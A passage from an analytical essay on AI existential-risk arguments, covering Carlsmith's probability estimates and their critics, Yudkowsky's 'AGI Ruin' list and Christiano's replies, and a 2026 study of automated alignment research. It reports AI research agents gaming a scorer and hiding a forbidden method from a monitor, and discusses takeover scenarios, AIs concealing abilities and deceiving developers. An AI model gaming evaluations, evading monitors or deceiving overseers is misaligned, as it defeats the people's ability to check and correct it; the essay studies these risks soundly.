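| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He had doubts about the second step because collections of specialised programs might do most of the valuable work without planning or understanding the wider world.

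For the third step, Carlsmith required only that a system avoid seeking power in the situations it actually met, which developers can partly control. He still expected this to be difficult, because developers choose systems by their behavior and don't directly control or understand the systems' objectives. For example, if people trained an AI by rating its actions out of ten, a sufficiently capable one could earn top marks by deceiving them. But he thought that training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, that testing would expose many bad systems, and that fifty years was a long time for research.

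The damage in the fourth step is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expected smaller failures first, which would give people a chance to respond. But he was pessimistic about international coordination and thought the least careful developers would put pressure on everyone else.

Carlsmith gave the fifth step only 40% because humanity would have some chance of recovering even from a trillion-dollar failure. He noted that nuclear accidents had led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, and that people had refrained from cloning humans. Recovery could fail if AI improved too quickly for anyone to learn from mistakes, if safe systems couldn't compete with riskier ones, or if misaligned systems behaved well until they were in a position to win. Unlike Yudkowsky's argument, Carlsmith's doesn't depend on a sudden jump in ability or on a single AI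 dominating the world.

Carlsmith said he hadn't thought much about the sixth step. The remaining 5% allows for AI systems creating a good future even after taking power from people against their will.

Carlsmith said he would add perhaps a percentage point or two to the 5.1% to account for power-seeking catastrophes that didn't fit all six steps. He considered all these numbers tentative, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), the post announcing the report, he wrote that the total ranged from 0.1% to 40% when he tried low and high values for every step.

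### The reviewers' numbers

Open Philanthropy asked reviewers to read the report and answer questions about it. Aschenbrenner's answers, *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), are dated 10 August. That December, Carlsmith published ten reviews and a summary of the reviewers' probabilities in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). He later added two more reviews, including one in October 2022 by Eli Lifland of the forecasting group Samotsvety. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, about the same steps.

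The reviewers' totals differed enormously, as these examples show:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, April 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
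| Superforecasters (medians) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

The superforecasters' 1% is their own estimate for all six steps together. Multiplying their medians for the individual steps would give a lower figure, 0.2%, because medians don't generally multiply the way one person's probabilities do.

Another reviewer, the philosopher David Thorstad, gave a figure of 0.00002%, or one in five million, far below any in the table. According to Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Thorstad later considered even that too high.

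Lifland and Carlsmith gave the same probability that APS systems would be possible by 2070, so the sixfold difference between their totals comes entirely from the later steps. If such systems become possible, their numbers imply a 46% chance of catastrophe for Lifland and about 8% for Carlsmith. Garfinkel expected such systems to take longer. He also doubted that planning would matter as much as Carlsmith thought, and thought it plausible that developers could easily select systems that didn't seek power. His numbers imply a chance of catastrophe of just over 1% once APS systems are possible.

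The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps and much less worried about the last three. They apparently expected people to build dangerous systems and then bring them under control. Aschenbrenner's total was also lower partly because he was less worried about the later steps. He thought AI systems that nobody had corrected would probably have only slightly wrong values, which might even be better than human values.

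These disagreements are much larger than Carlsmith's later change of mind. Moving from 5% to 10% roughly doubles the odds of catastrophe, while Lifland's odds are more than a hundred times Garfinkel's. They had all studied the same long, careful argument and still did not come close to agreeing.

### Whether the six steps made the answer too low

In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Rob Bensinger objected that a 5% estimate meant being 95% confident that the catastrophe wouldn't happen by 2070, which seemed to him far too confident. He asked what the world would have to look like for the danger to seem likely. He argued that if catastrophe was coming, a long and careful study shouldn't end with 94% confidence that it wasn't.

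Bensinger suspected the "multiple-stage fallacy", Yudkowsky's name for making almost any event look improbable by dividing it into many steps, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying the probabilities together. In the report, Carlsmith had listed three ways this problem could arise. People may fail to imagine how their views would change if the earlier steps had happened. They may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability. And the conclusion may be true even if one of the steps is false.

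Reluctance to give high probabilities has a large effect when six of them are multiplied together. Anyone who thinks it overconfident to go above 90% on a single question about the future can't get an overall probability above 53%, whatever the evidence. If each step has a probability of 80%, the result is 26%. To report a 90% chance of catastrophe, a person would need an average of about 98% for each step.

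In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares called the report "clear, extensive, and well-reasoned". But he objected to presenting the danger as conjunctive, meaning that several steps must all happen for catastrophe to occur. He thought it might be more natural to treat the danger as disjunctive, meaning that any one of several routes would be enough.

Lifland made a similar complaint in his review, that people who go through Carlsmith's steps tend to imagine one AI system, or one group of them, and ask whether it would take over. He thought they should also ask how humanity could reach a situation in which nobody would deploy a system that could take over. He compared this to planning in a board game, where players look for positions from which they would probably win. If, for example, ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of deploying a system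 that took over, the chance that at least one of them would do so would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A reader who considered only one developer might estimate the total risk at 10%.

Carlsmith replied to Lifland that aiming for a good outcome would bring in too many subjects outside the report, including misuse of AI and dangers unrelated to AI. He agreed that humanity needs to reach a situation where no developer deploys a system that disempowers everyone, and that he could have emphasised this more. Lifland answered that people could apply his approach to catastrophe alone.

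Carlsmith's general defence of splitting the argument into steps was that a single overall estimate has its own bias, because it can hide how many things have to happen. As a check, he added shorter versions of the argument to the report. One has three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and gives 4.6%. He also restated the steps as ways of avoiding catastrophe. He admitted that these versions proved little, since he was used to thinking in terms of the original six steps and had tried to make all his numbers consistent.

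One participant in the discussion of the draft wrote that good forecasters often divide a question into steps, which helps in geopolitics because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. The participant added that disjunctive arguments can also mislead, because someone who lists several fairly plausible routes to an event may become too confident that one of them will occur.

Carlsmith also predicted that people who rejected his total would disagree with his probabilities for individual steps. Lifland's review supports this, since he used all six steps and still arrived at 30%. It also shows that the method doesn't force a low answer. But Soares and Lifland thought the format encouraged people to choose low probabilities for the steps, and comparing their totals can't show whether it does. A better test would be to randomly assign similar people different forms of the question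 and compare their answers.

Carlsmith's answer about catastrophes that don't fit the six steps was less convincing. He argued that the last three steps are part of almost any such catastrophe, so the most likely exceptions were cases where there was no strong incentive to build APS systems, or where safe ones weren't much harder to build than unsafe ones. For instance, scientists might build a dangerous system out of curiosity. He doubted that these cases made up more than about half of the risk. But if they made up half, the total would be twice 5.1%, or just over 10%, and he had allowed only one or two percentage points for them.

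### The estimate of May 2022

In May 2022 Carlsmith added notes to the report's abstract, its introduction and its section on probabilities, saying that his estimate was now above 10%. He left the six original probabilities in place and published no new ones. He gave no upper limit, so his new estimate could have been 11% or much higher.

Carlsmith gave his fullest explanation a year later, in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (May 2023), an essay about how people's worries change as AI improves. He wrote that he had realised "fairly quickly" after releasing the report that 5% was too low, and had more than doubled it soon afterwards. He gave no date, but his account suggests that he changed his mind well before he added the notes, and perhaps before the AI results of 2022.

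Carlsmith had reconsidered what 5% implied. Since he gave APS systems a 65% chance of arriving by 2070, a total of 5% meant only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if they did arrive. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, he wrote that he expected to feel "more than 8% scared" if he were confronted with a machine that was better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, or with billions of them.

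The change therefore concerned how dangerous APS systems would be once they existed. Carlsmith didn't attribute it to an earlier arrival date, and his original numbers show that an earlier date could not have been enough by itself. As an illustration, suppose he had become certain that APS systems would be possible by 2070 and had changed nothing else:

100% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% = 7.9%

Adding the same one or two points for other power-seeking catastrophes would bring this to between 8.9% and 9.9%. To get the six steps above 10% while keeping the first at 65%, he would have needed to put the chance of catastrophe given such systems above 15%, about twice what his original numbers implied. He could have done this in many ways. The following changes are also only illustrations, since he never said which he made:

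| Change to the April 2021 numbers | Total |
|---|---|
| Step 1 from 65% to 100% | 7.9% |
| Step 3 from 40% to 80% | 10.3% |
| Step 3 from 40% to 55%, step 5 from 40% to 60% | 10.6% |
| Step 1 from 65% to 80%, step 3 from 40% to 50%, step 5 from 40% to 55% | 10.9% |

An earlier arrival could still matter indirectly. Carlsmith gave the third step only 40% partly because researchers had about fifty years to make progress. If he had come to expect APS systems in fifteen years, he would have had a reason to raise that probability too.

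Other people's opinions may also have influenced him. In his exchange with Bensinger, Carlsmith doubted that most safety researchers outside MIRI put the danger above 10%, and he asked for more public data. Another participant offered to bet against Bensinger's claim, and the argument led to Bensinger's survey of May 2021, in which a small majority of the relevant respondents gave estimates above 10%. Carlsmith never said the survey had changed his mind. He had warned in the report that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it, and that this probably affected his judgement in ways he couldn't fully correct.

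### Changes of mind that people can see coming

People often become more worried about AI when a better system is released, even if they had expected it to be about that good. In his 2023 essay, Carlsmith argued that this usually means they were not worried enough before. If they can foresee what they will learn, their present estimate should already account for it.

The rule is that a person's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. This allows them to know the probable direction of a change. Carlsmith's example concerned GPT-6, which was hypothetical in 2023. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart", and puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their estimate today should be:

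80% × 50% + 20% × 10% = 42%

They will probably become more worried, because their estimate has an 80% chance of rising to 50%. But it would rise by only 8 points, whereas it would fall by 32 points if GPT-6 disappoints, so the expected change is zero.

Carlsmith thought people go wrong when they can't vividly imagine the future they are predicting. Such a person might say that the chance of catastrophe would be 20% if GPT-6 turned out to be scary, then actually see it and feel that the chance was 50%. Before the release, they would have been happy to promise to sell for $30, if GPT-6 proved scary, a ticket that paid $100 in a catastrophe, because they expected it to be worth $20. Once they had seen the model, they would think they were giving away a ticket worth $50. (He set aside the obvious difficulty of collecting on such a bet.)

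Carlsmith also stated a limit on how likely people should think it is that their estimates will grow by a given factor. If a person's estimate is p and there is a probability q that it will become at least x times as large, the average of their future estimates is at least q × x × p. That average must equal p, so q can't be more than 1/x. Someone who puts the danger at 1% should therefore see at most a 50% chance that their estimate will ever reach 2%, and at most a 10% chance that it will ever reach 10%.

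By this rule, Carlsmith should have thought in April 2021 that there was less than a 50% chance of his estimate ever more than doubling. Events with a probability just under 50% happen often, so the increase doesn't prove he made a mistake. He would have made one if he could have predicted the increase, or if nothing surprising had caused it.

Some increases are predictable and reasonable. In an example that Carlsmith credited to the researcher Katja Grace, a person in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall would be big enough to kill them. Their chance of dying is therefore 8%. A mile downstream, they will see a sign only if there is no waterfall. They should expect to see no sign, which will raise their estimate to 10%.

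In Carlsmith's report, APS systems correspond to the waterfall. As years passed and nothing stopped AI from improving, he could have expected his estimate to rise from 5.1% towards 7.9%, the same limit as in the calculation about timing. To go past that limit to over 10%, he needed either unexpectedly bad evidence about the later steps or a correction to his original judgement of them.

Carlsmith asked whether he had received enough worrying evidence after April 2021 to justify the change and answered "Maybe". If he had instead been "just wrong", he thought it best to admit it and try to do better. He also thanked Daniel Kokotajlo, a reviewer of the report, for pointing out some of these patterns to him years earlier.

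Carlsmith's explanation depends on trusting the fear he expected to feel, though he acknowledged that such feelings can mislead. For example, a person who is afraid of flying knows they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate in advance. Carlsmith trusted his future self on AI because he expected to know much more about it by then. He also thought that if advanced AI turned out to feel less frightening up close, he should count this as evidence that he had been too worried.

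Readers who don't share his confidence in this imagined reaction have little reason to raise their own estimates just because he raised his. He described no new argument about alignment and named no step he now saw differently. His account is much better evidence that the 5% had understated his own worry than that the risk is higher.

It is also hard to tell a lasting change from ordinary variation. Carlsmith's central estimate had already moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, and he wrote in 2023 that on some days he couldn't see how things would go well, while on others the argument for catastrophe seemed oddly specific. A commenter on the essay showed that someone whose estimates are consistent shouldn't expect many such swings. The probability of rising from 20% to 30% is at most 2/3, and the probability of falling from 30% to 20% is at most 7/8, so the chance of ten complete swings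 is at most about half a percent. Carlsmith agreed. Grace had suggested to him that people can keep only some of the evidence in mind at a time, so their estimates change with what they are considering. If so, a published estimate may depend partly on the day it was written.

Carlsmith didn't want people to use these rules to defend their old estimates. Someone who had given a tiny probability might refuse to move to 20% because they had once considered such a change almost impossible, when their earlier number had been far too low. He gave the same advice to people nearly certain of catastrophe, who might otherwise miss signs of hope.

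In the essay, Carlsmith wrote only that he had more than doubled his own 5% estimate, without giving a new figure. He added that he had felt more worried over the previous six months, as companies began to race openly and Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to manipulate its users. He suspected that some of this worry came from the same mistake, because he had already expected language models to improve quickly and had still been surprised when he used them.

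## The list of lethalities: why one failure would be final

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), posted on LessWrong on 5 June, gives the technical argument missing from "Death with Dignity". It lists 43 numbered reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He had tried several times to organise them properly and failed, because people had different ideas about why AGI would be survivable and each wanted him to address theirs first. He published what he called "a poorly organized list of individual rants" because the alternative was to publish nothing.

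In the first nine items, Yudkowsky argues that somebody has to align a dangerous AI and will get only one attempt. In items 10 to 36, he argues that existing methods would not produce a safe one, and in the last seven he describes a research field that he thought was making no real progress. He assumed readers already accepted two older ideas. One, called orthogonality, is that an AI of any intelligence could have almost any goal. The other, instrumental convergence, is that most goals give an AI reasons to survive and gain power.

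Yudkowsky set a low bar for success. He would accept a powerful AGI that did its job with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he would count alignment as solved if anyone survived. He didn't require a mathematical proof of safety or an AI with perfect human values. He thought nearly all the difficulty lay in avoiding near-certain extinction, and that a team that managed this could probably bring the risk below 5% with only slightly more effort. He gave no argument for this last claim, but it helps explain why his estimate was so extreme, because it leaves little room for outcomes in which people partly solve alignment and face, say, a 30% chance of extinction.

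Yudkowsky didn't think the problem was impossible. He thought people could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months if they had the textbook from the future that he had mentioned to Ngo. For decades, most neural networks used a fragile function called a sigmoid, until researchers found that a much simpler one, which replaces negative numbers with zero, worked far better. Yudkowsky expected people to face the first dangerous AGI with alignment methods as fragile as sigmoids, before they had found the simpler ones that work.

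### The first critical try

The list begins with the claim that AI will not stop at human ability. DeepMind's AlphaZero surpassed everything people had learned about Go after about a day of playing against itself, without studying any human games. The example shows that AI can exceed human knowledge, although Go is an unusually easy case, because a program can play millions of games and immediately learn who won, while a biologist has to wait for experiments. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, published on 19 June, Christiano agreed that AI would eventually be "wildly superhuman". He thought it could go from doing a tiny share of the world's intellectual work to doing most of it within a few years.

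Yudkowsky next argues that an AI far more capable than people could overpower them with only a modest connection to the outside world, such as internet access and someone to persuade or pay. His usual example is an AI that designs molecular machines and uses them to kill everyone at once. He means this as a lower bound on what such an AI could do.

Christiano accepted that humanity would have very little chance of keeping control if extremely powerful unaligned systems were running somewhere, and he thought the end might come as an abrupt coup. He disagreed about what would happen first, expecting that by the time any AI could defeat everyone with nanotechnology, less capable systems would have killed people in "more boring ways" or transformed human research. He also doubted that an AI would hide its abilities while waiting for an opportunity, because developers train AI to do impressive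 things and training would tend to weed out any system that held back.

One of his commenters thought training was too imperfect to rule this out, and pointed out that an AI could overpower people with technology much less advanced than nanotechnology. If so, the systems just before the first deadly one might look no more alarming than any other new model. This is a good reply to anyone who expects a clear warning, but it doesn't refute Christiano's main point that the first AI able to take over would have to do so in a world that already contained other systems almost as capable.

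The third item introduces the first critical try, the first time anyone runs a system able to kill everyone if its developers have failed to align it. People can correct mistakes in weaker systems, but nobody would be left to correct a mistake in this one. Yudkowsky thought practically all the danger came from having no second chance. Suppose, for illustration, that each serious attempt at alignment has a 10% chance of working. If people could retry after failing, 20 independent attempts would raise their chance of succeeding at least once to 88%. Real retries would help even more, since people would learn from each failure.

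Christiano agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thought Yudkowsky often moved from this to the separate claim that nobody can learn about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Researchers could already build small models that fail in instructive ways, and they had standards for understanding neural networks that they couldn't yet meet. In the example above, such work would raise the 10% before anyone had to rely on it.

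The accusation is unfair to the third item, where Yudkowsky wrote that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems. The two men disagreed about how much of that information would still apply to a dangerous system, which is the subject of the items after the first nine. The commenter who doubted that training would weed out systems that hide their abilities suggested a position between them. On this view, learning everything possible in advance would prevent only "the really embarrassing failures". Other failures would first appear in dangerous systems, and people would be exposed to them until AI had helped to solve alignment.

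### Why safe, weak AI would not be enough

A cautious developer could avoid the critical try by building only AI too weak to hurt anyone, but Yudkowsky argued that this wouldn't prevent another laboratory, such as Facebook's, from destroying the world six months later. He concluded that somebody would have to use an AGI to stop everyone else from doing so. This is the pivotal act he had argued about with Ngo, and in *AGI Ruin* he turned it into a test for alignment proposals by asking how a method could align a system able to shut down all the GPUs in the world. He wrote that many clever ideas fail this test because the system either couldn't shut down the GPUs or would no longer be easy to align.

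Yudkowsky denied that there are any "pivotal weak acts", meaning acts that would stop every other developer but that an AI could perform while still too weak to be dangerous. Other developers don't want to be stopped, and they are about as capable as the people who would like to stop them. If those people could find a way by themselves, they could do it now. They would therefore need an AI that could think of things they couldn't, and he didn't believe that such an AI would be harmless. As an example of an act too weak to stop other developers, he imagined deploying GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, on Twitter to give people scientifically literate arguments.

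He also argued that developers could not make the AI safe by teaching it only harmless skills, repeating the comparison with red and blue cars that he had used against Ngo. A safe AGI would therefore be able to kill everyone but designed not to. He compared it to the core of a nuclear reactor, which melts down unless its operators keep the safety features working.

Yudkowsky's conclusion follows only if any AI able to stop all other AGI projects could also kill everyone if it were misaligned. Otherwise, a developer could stop the other projects with an AI too weak to kill everyone. His main evidence is that nobody had been able to name a way to do this, which is only as strong as the search for one had been. Some suggestions also fail for the reason he gave. A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a June 2022 post by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, proposed using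 AGI to create detailed simulations of human brains and running thousands of fast copies of the best thinkers. This would destroy nobody's property, but an AI able to build such simulations might well be able to kill everyone.

Christiano objected to looking for a single decisive act. He thought aligned AI could reduce the danger by advancing alignment research and by demonstrating the risk convincingly. It could also use up what he called "free energy", the opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. None of these contributions would have to be decisive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% a year for five years. The total chance is then 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If better research shortened the dangerous period to two years and better policy halved the yearly chance, the total would fall to 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

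Yudkowsky would dispute the assumptions in this example. He expected the number of groups able to build AGI to grow every year, and any one of them could kill everyone. The yearly risk would then keep rising until something stopped it, and he thought only a pivotal act could. One of Christiano's commenters thought Christiano's hopes required a lot of time. Christiano gave about a 15% chance of a "singularity", or runaway AI progress, by 2030 and about 40% by 2040. The commenter expected it sooner, which would leave less time for governments to understand the danger and for alignment research to mature.

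### The case against planning a pivotal act

Critch had attacked the whole idea earlier that year in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). The post was aimed at people who wanted the first company with a safe AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force, using hacking, sabotage, propaganda or threats. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously advocated this, though he was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic didn't seem to agree with them.

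Critch accepted that AGI could cause human extinction, and that even if the first developer built a safe one, somebody else would probably build an unsafe one later unless the world prevented it. But he didn't think the first developer had to be the one to prevent it. He thought a company would probably develop surprising capabilities well before AGI, and could show them to influential outsiders who would then help regulate the technology. He even wanted humanity to have ways of disabling computer hardware in an emergency, such as an electromagnetic pulse, but he didn't want AI companies planning to use them.

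He argued that such a plan would do harm long before anyone carried it out. A company with this aim would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy. Other organisations would stop cooperating with it, and as it grew, its own staff would suspect one another of disloyalty. Former staff would tell competitors about the plan, and those competitors, fearing for their own safety, would take more risks to finish first. Once the company had a powerful AI, its staff would feel pressure to act rashly, before anyone could stop them.

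His readers were divided. One asked why demonstrations would persuade governments to restrict AI when they hadn't persuaded them to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. The reader wrote that banning this research ought to be easier, because people know what a plague looks like and nobody makes a fortune from the work. This reader thought a company acting alone was "multiple orders of magnitude" more likely to succeed than governments acting together, even after allowing for Critch's objections, but offered no evidence for the figure.

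Another reader asked what the company would do after melting the GPUs, since every government would treat it as an enemy and the factories would start making more GPUs. To prevent this, the company would need an AI able to defeat all the world's armed forces, and it would probably have to become a world government. The first reader conceded that melting the GPUs once wouldn't be enough. This concession supports Yudkowsky's view that a pivotal act requires a very dangerous AI, but it also makes attempting such an act look even less sensible.

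Christiano similarly argued that an AI company strong enough to restrict everyone else's computers could also dictate a new world order, so states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. He thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how hard it would be to take over the world in secret and how forcefully governments would respond. He admitted that strict international limits on computing would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he gave them a much higher chance than Yudkowsky gave human survival.

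Yudkowsky repeated in the list that he didn't advocate burning GPUs. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, published 12 days later, Critch said he wasn't sure whether the list was advising AI companies to plan this, but thought people could read it that way. Even a misreading would cause the kind of harm Critch was concerned about, because competitors respond to what they think a company intends.

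### The first nine items in 2026

In April 2026, lc, a pseudonymous LessWrong author who is not an alignment researcher, went back through the list item by item. They reread the reviews others wrote in 2022, looked at later alignment papers and asked people who knew the field better for comments. If an item seemed to imply something about the AI of 2026, and not only about much more powerful systems, they compared it with what had happened. They warned that they might have misread some items, because it isn't always clear which systems Yudkowsky meant. One reviewer rejected this method because he expected a new kind of AI to replace current models before AGI.

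lc still agreed with most of the list, but concluded that four years of progress had been kinder to Christiano's predictions than to Yudkowsky's. Their verdicts on the items in this part of the argument were:

| Item | Claim | lc's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI will not stop at human ability | Agrees |
| 2 | A far more capable AI could overpower humanity | Agrees |
| 3 | Nobody can correct a failure on the first critical try | True of an arbitrarily powerful AI |
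| 5 | Building weak, safe AI does not stop other developers | Agrees |
| 6 | Somebody has to perform a pivotal act | Misleading, because less dramatic contributions could also help |
| 7 | No weak AI could perform one | Doubtful, because reducing the risk may take different skills from killing everyone |
| 8 | An AI that learns useful skills will readily learn dangerous ones | Wrong in the way that matters |
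| 9 | A safe AGI must be able to kill everyone and not do it | Agrees, but thinks it close to a truism |

The verdict on item 8 caused the most argument. lc pointed out that AI companies spend billions of dollars on practice tasks for particular skills, and that models improve at those skills much faster than at anything else. Developers might therefore be able to train AI specifically to help with alignment, for example by catching other models when they cheat. A commenter replied that the companies had done the reverse, making models that were poor at the conceptual side of alignment and best at writing software and AI research, which are among the skills safety researchers would most like AI to lack. The commenter also thought special training could push one skill only slightly ahead of the others. A second commenter agreed more with lc, because training on particular tasks had improved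 other abilities less than the commenter had thought possible.

During this exchange, lc admitted overstating Yudkowsky's claim in one comment. Yudkowsky had said that an AI able to do enough to save the world would also have the abilities that make it dangerous, not that every AI must be good at everything, which any chess program would disprove. The uneven skills of current models show that "readily" was too strong a word, but not that developers can teach AI to do alignment research without also making it better at building more powerful AI.

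### AI as an alignment researcher

Christiano's hopes for AI-assisted alignment don't require the two kinds of research to be separable. He expected AI to suggest ideas, find problems with them and propose changes well before it could double the pace of AI research. By the time it could do that, he thought, it could greatly speed up alignment research too. He also thought AI might well become superhuman at research before it did at manipulating people, since developers would train it mainly for research and give it research tools. He granted that none of this makes the problem go away. He withdrew a stronger claim, that AI would make human alignment researchers obsolete while it was still worse than people in many ways, after a commenter questioned it.

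By 2026, researchers could test part of this. In April, Anthropic asked in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) whether AI could speed up alignment research as it was already speeding up AI development. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had given AI agents the open problem of how to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. The agents proposed ideas, ran the experiments and did better than human researchers.

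In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried a wider range of problems that August. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each one, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, invented training methods and tried them on small models, with about half an hour of training per attempt.

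A separate program scored each attempt on three to five tests, measuring how much of the gap to a perfect score the attempt had closed. For example, going from 60% to 80% on a test closes half the gap. The program combined the results with a geometric mean, so an attempt scored zero if it failed to improve on any one test. The program also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's other abilities.

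For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the agents' best method also worked on a test they had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the ten. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues didn't treat this as a fair contest, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts, so it was partly luck. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, so companies could afford to run many of them.

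In the experiment most relevant to Christiano's argument, a slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten kinds of misbehaviour. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. If each generation of AI could align the next in this way, alignment could keep up without anyone performing a pivotal act. However, Sonnet 5 was working towards a good score on the same audit, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement would last through heavy training on other tasks. Anthropic called the results "early positive signals".

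This is good evidence for Christiano's prediction that AI would do useful alignment work before it could overpower humanity, but much weaker evidence that this work will be enough. The agents could make progress because people had already identified each kind of misbehaviour and written tests for it. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the version of the study on Anthropic's blog, omits the important qualification "well-characterized" from its title. Yudkowsky was most worried about failures that nobody has seen yet, or that an AI deliberately conceals, and agents can't train a model against a failure that no test detects.

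A monitoring program also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. In a few cases they tried to hide a forbidden method from the program that reviewed their proposals. None of the cheating affected the reported results, but Chen and colleagues noted that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. An agent that tried harder might tamper with the scoring itself.

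They also warned that some failures may appear only after an AI has been working for days, so each experiment would take much longer than half an hour. Alignment research might then progress more slowly than capabilities research, where developers get feedback more easily. Even if AI made both kinds of research five times faster, researchers would be no more likely to finish alignment first, and governments would have a fifth of the time to respond.

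## The list of lethalities: why training would not produce a safe system

In items 10 to 36 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that training shapes what an AI does while people can still correct it, but does very little to determine what it will do once they can't. Christiano responded to most of these points in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepted several, and for the rest he usually objected that Yudkowsky was much more confident than his arguments justified.

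### Practising for a task nobody can rehearse

Developers can't train an AI not to kill people by letting it try and correcting it afterwards. They have to train it while it is too weak to be dangerous, or in settings where it can do no harm, and hope that its good behaviour carries over. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the situations a system trained in and those it later faces. Yudkowsky expected a very large shift, partly because he had in mind an AI that would carry out a pivotal act. Developers couldn't let it fail at such an act a thousand times, because other people would notice. The AI would have to succeed at something it had never practised, and stay aligned while doing it.

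Yudkowsky gave several reasons why training might mislead developers. A more intelligent system has more options, so a problem may first appear at a high level of ability, or return after developers thought they had fixed it. An AI in a toy exercise also doesn't face the most important choice, whether to overpower its makers, because it seriously considers this only when it expects to win. Yudkowsky thought that training against simulated versions of this choice would produce a patchwork of inhibitions that would fail in a superintelligence. If abilities improved quickly, several safeguards might fail at about the same time.

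Yudkowsky also made a rough guess at how much the rehearsals would miss. If deception of the developers emerges about midway through the sequence of alignment problems, then about half of the problems would first appear in systems that had already begun to deceive, and developers couldn't trust what they observed. He allowed that researchers might deliberately produce the later problems early, but said they would have to foresee all of them, reproduce them realistically, and find solutions that still worked in the dangerous system.

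Christiano replied that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, he argued, everyone dies and the later problems don't matter, but if they solve it, they can observe the later problems without being deceived. He concluded that the hidden problems add little to the overall danger. His argument holds if researchers can tell whether they have solved deception. If they wrongly think they have, they will carry on while the other problems stay hidden.

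He also denied that developers would need alignment to hold through one drastic shift, because they can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases, so that each version differs only a little from the last. He expected early systems to carry out ambitious projects by learning smaller tasks with quick feedback and combining them in large collaborations that would at first involve many people.

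Suppose developers go from harmless models to superintelligence in 20 upgrades, and alignment has a 2% chance of failing at each. The probability that it survives all 20 is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If developers caught and repaired nine failures out of ten, the probability would rise to about 96%. These numbers are invented, but they show that small steps help a great deal when people can see the failures, which a deceptive AI would try to hide.

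Vanessa Kosoy, the alignment researcher who had questioned Yudkowsky's estimate in April, later assessed Christiano's reply for LessWrong's review of 2022 posts. She doubted that gradual progress would leave enough time between steps. Christiano had modelled AI progress with the equation dx/dt = x², in which ability x grows smoothly but becomes infinite at a finite date. Kosoy suggested that AI designed specifically to improve itself might start a second, steeper curve that eventually overtakes the first.

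If the equation is dx/dt = kx², where x is ability, the time left before ability becomes infinite is 1/(kx). For example, with k = 1 and x = 0.1, ten years remain. If a new method with k = 10 reaches the same ability at that moment, ability doesn't jump, but only one year remains. Developers could still train continuously, but they would have a tenth of the time to find and repair each failure.

### What training rewards and what the system wants

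Yudkowsky's main evidence about how goals form is human evolution. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on, directly or through relatives. Yet it produced people who care about food, sex and much else, and hardly any who try to maximise their fitness. This is a failure of inner alignment, in which the goals a system acquires in training don't match the objective it was trained on. He also pointed out that the failure came late, when contraception arrived in a burst of new technology, rather than earlier with farming.

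Yudkowsky thought developers had no general way to put a particular goal into a system, or to check that it was there. They could only score the system's behaviour, and a system with a different goal might behave well for as long as doing so served that goal.

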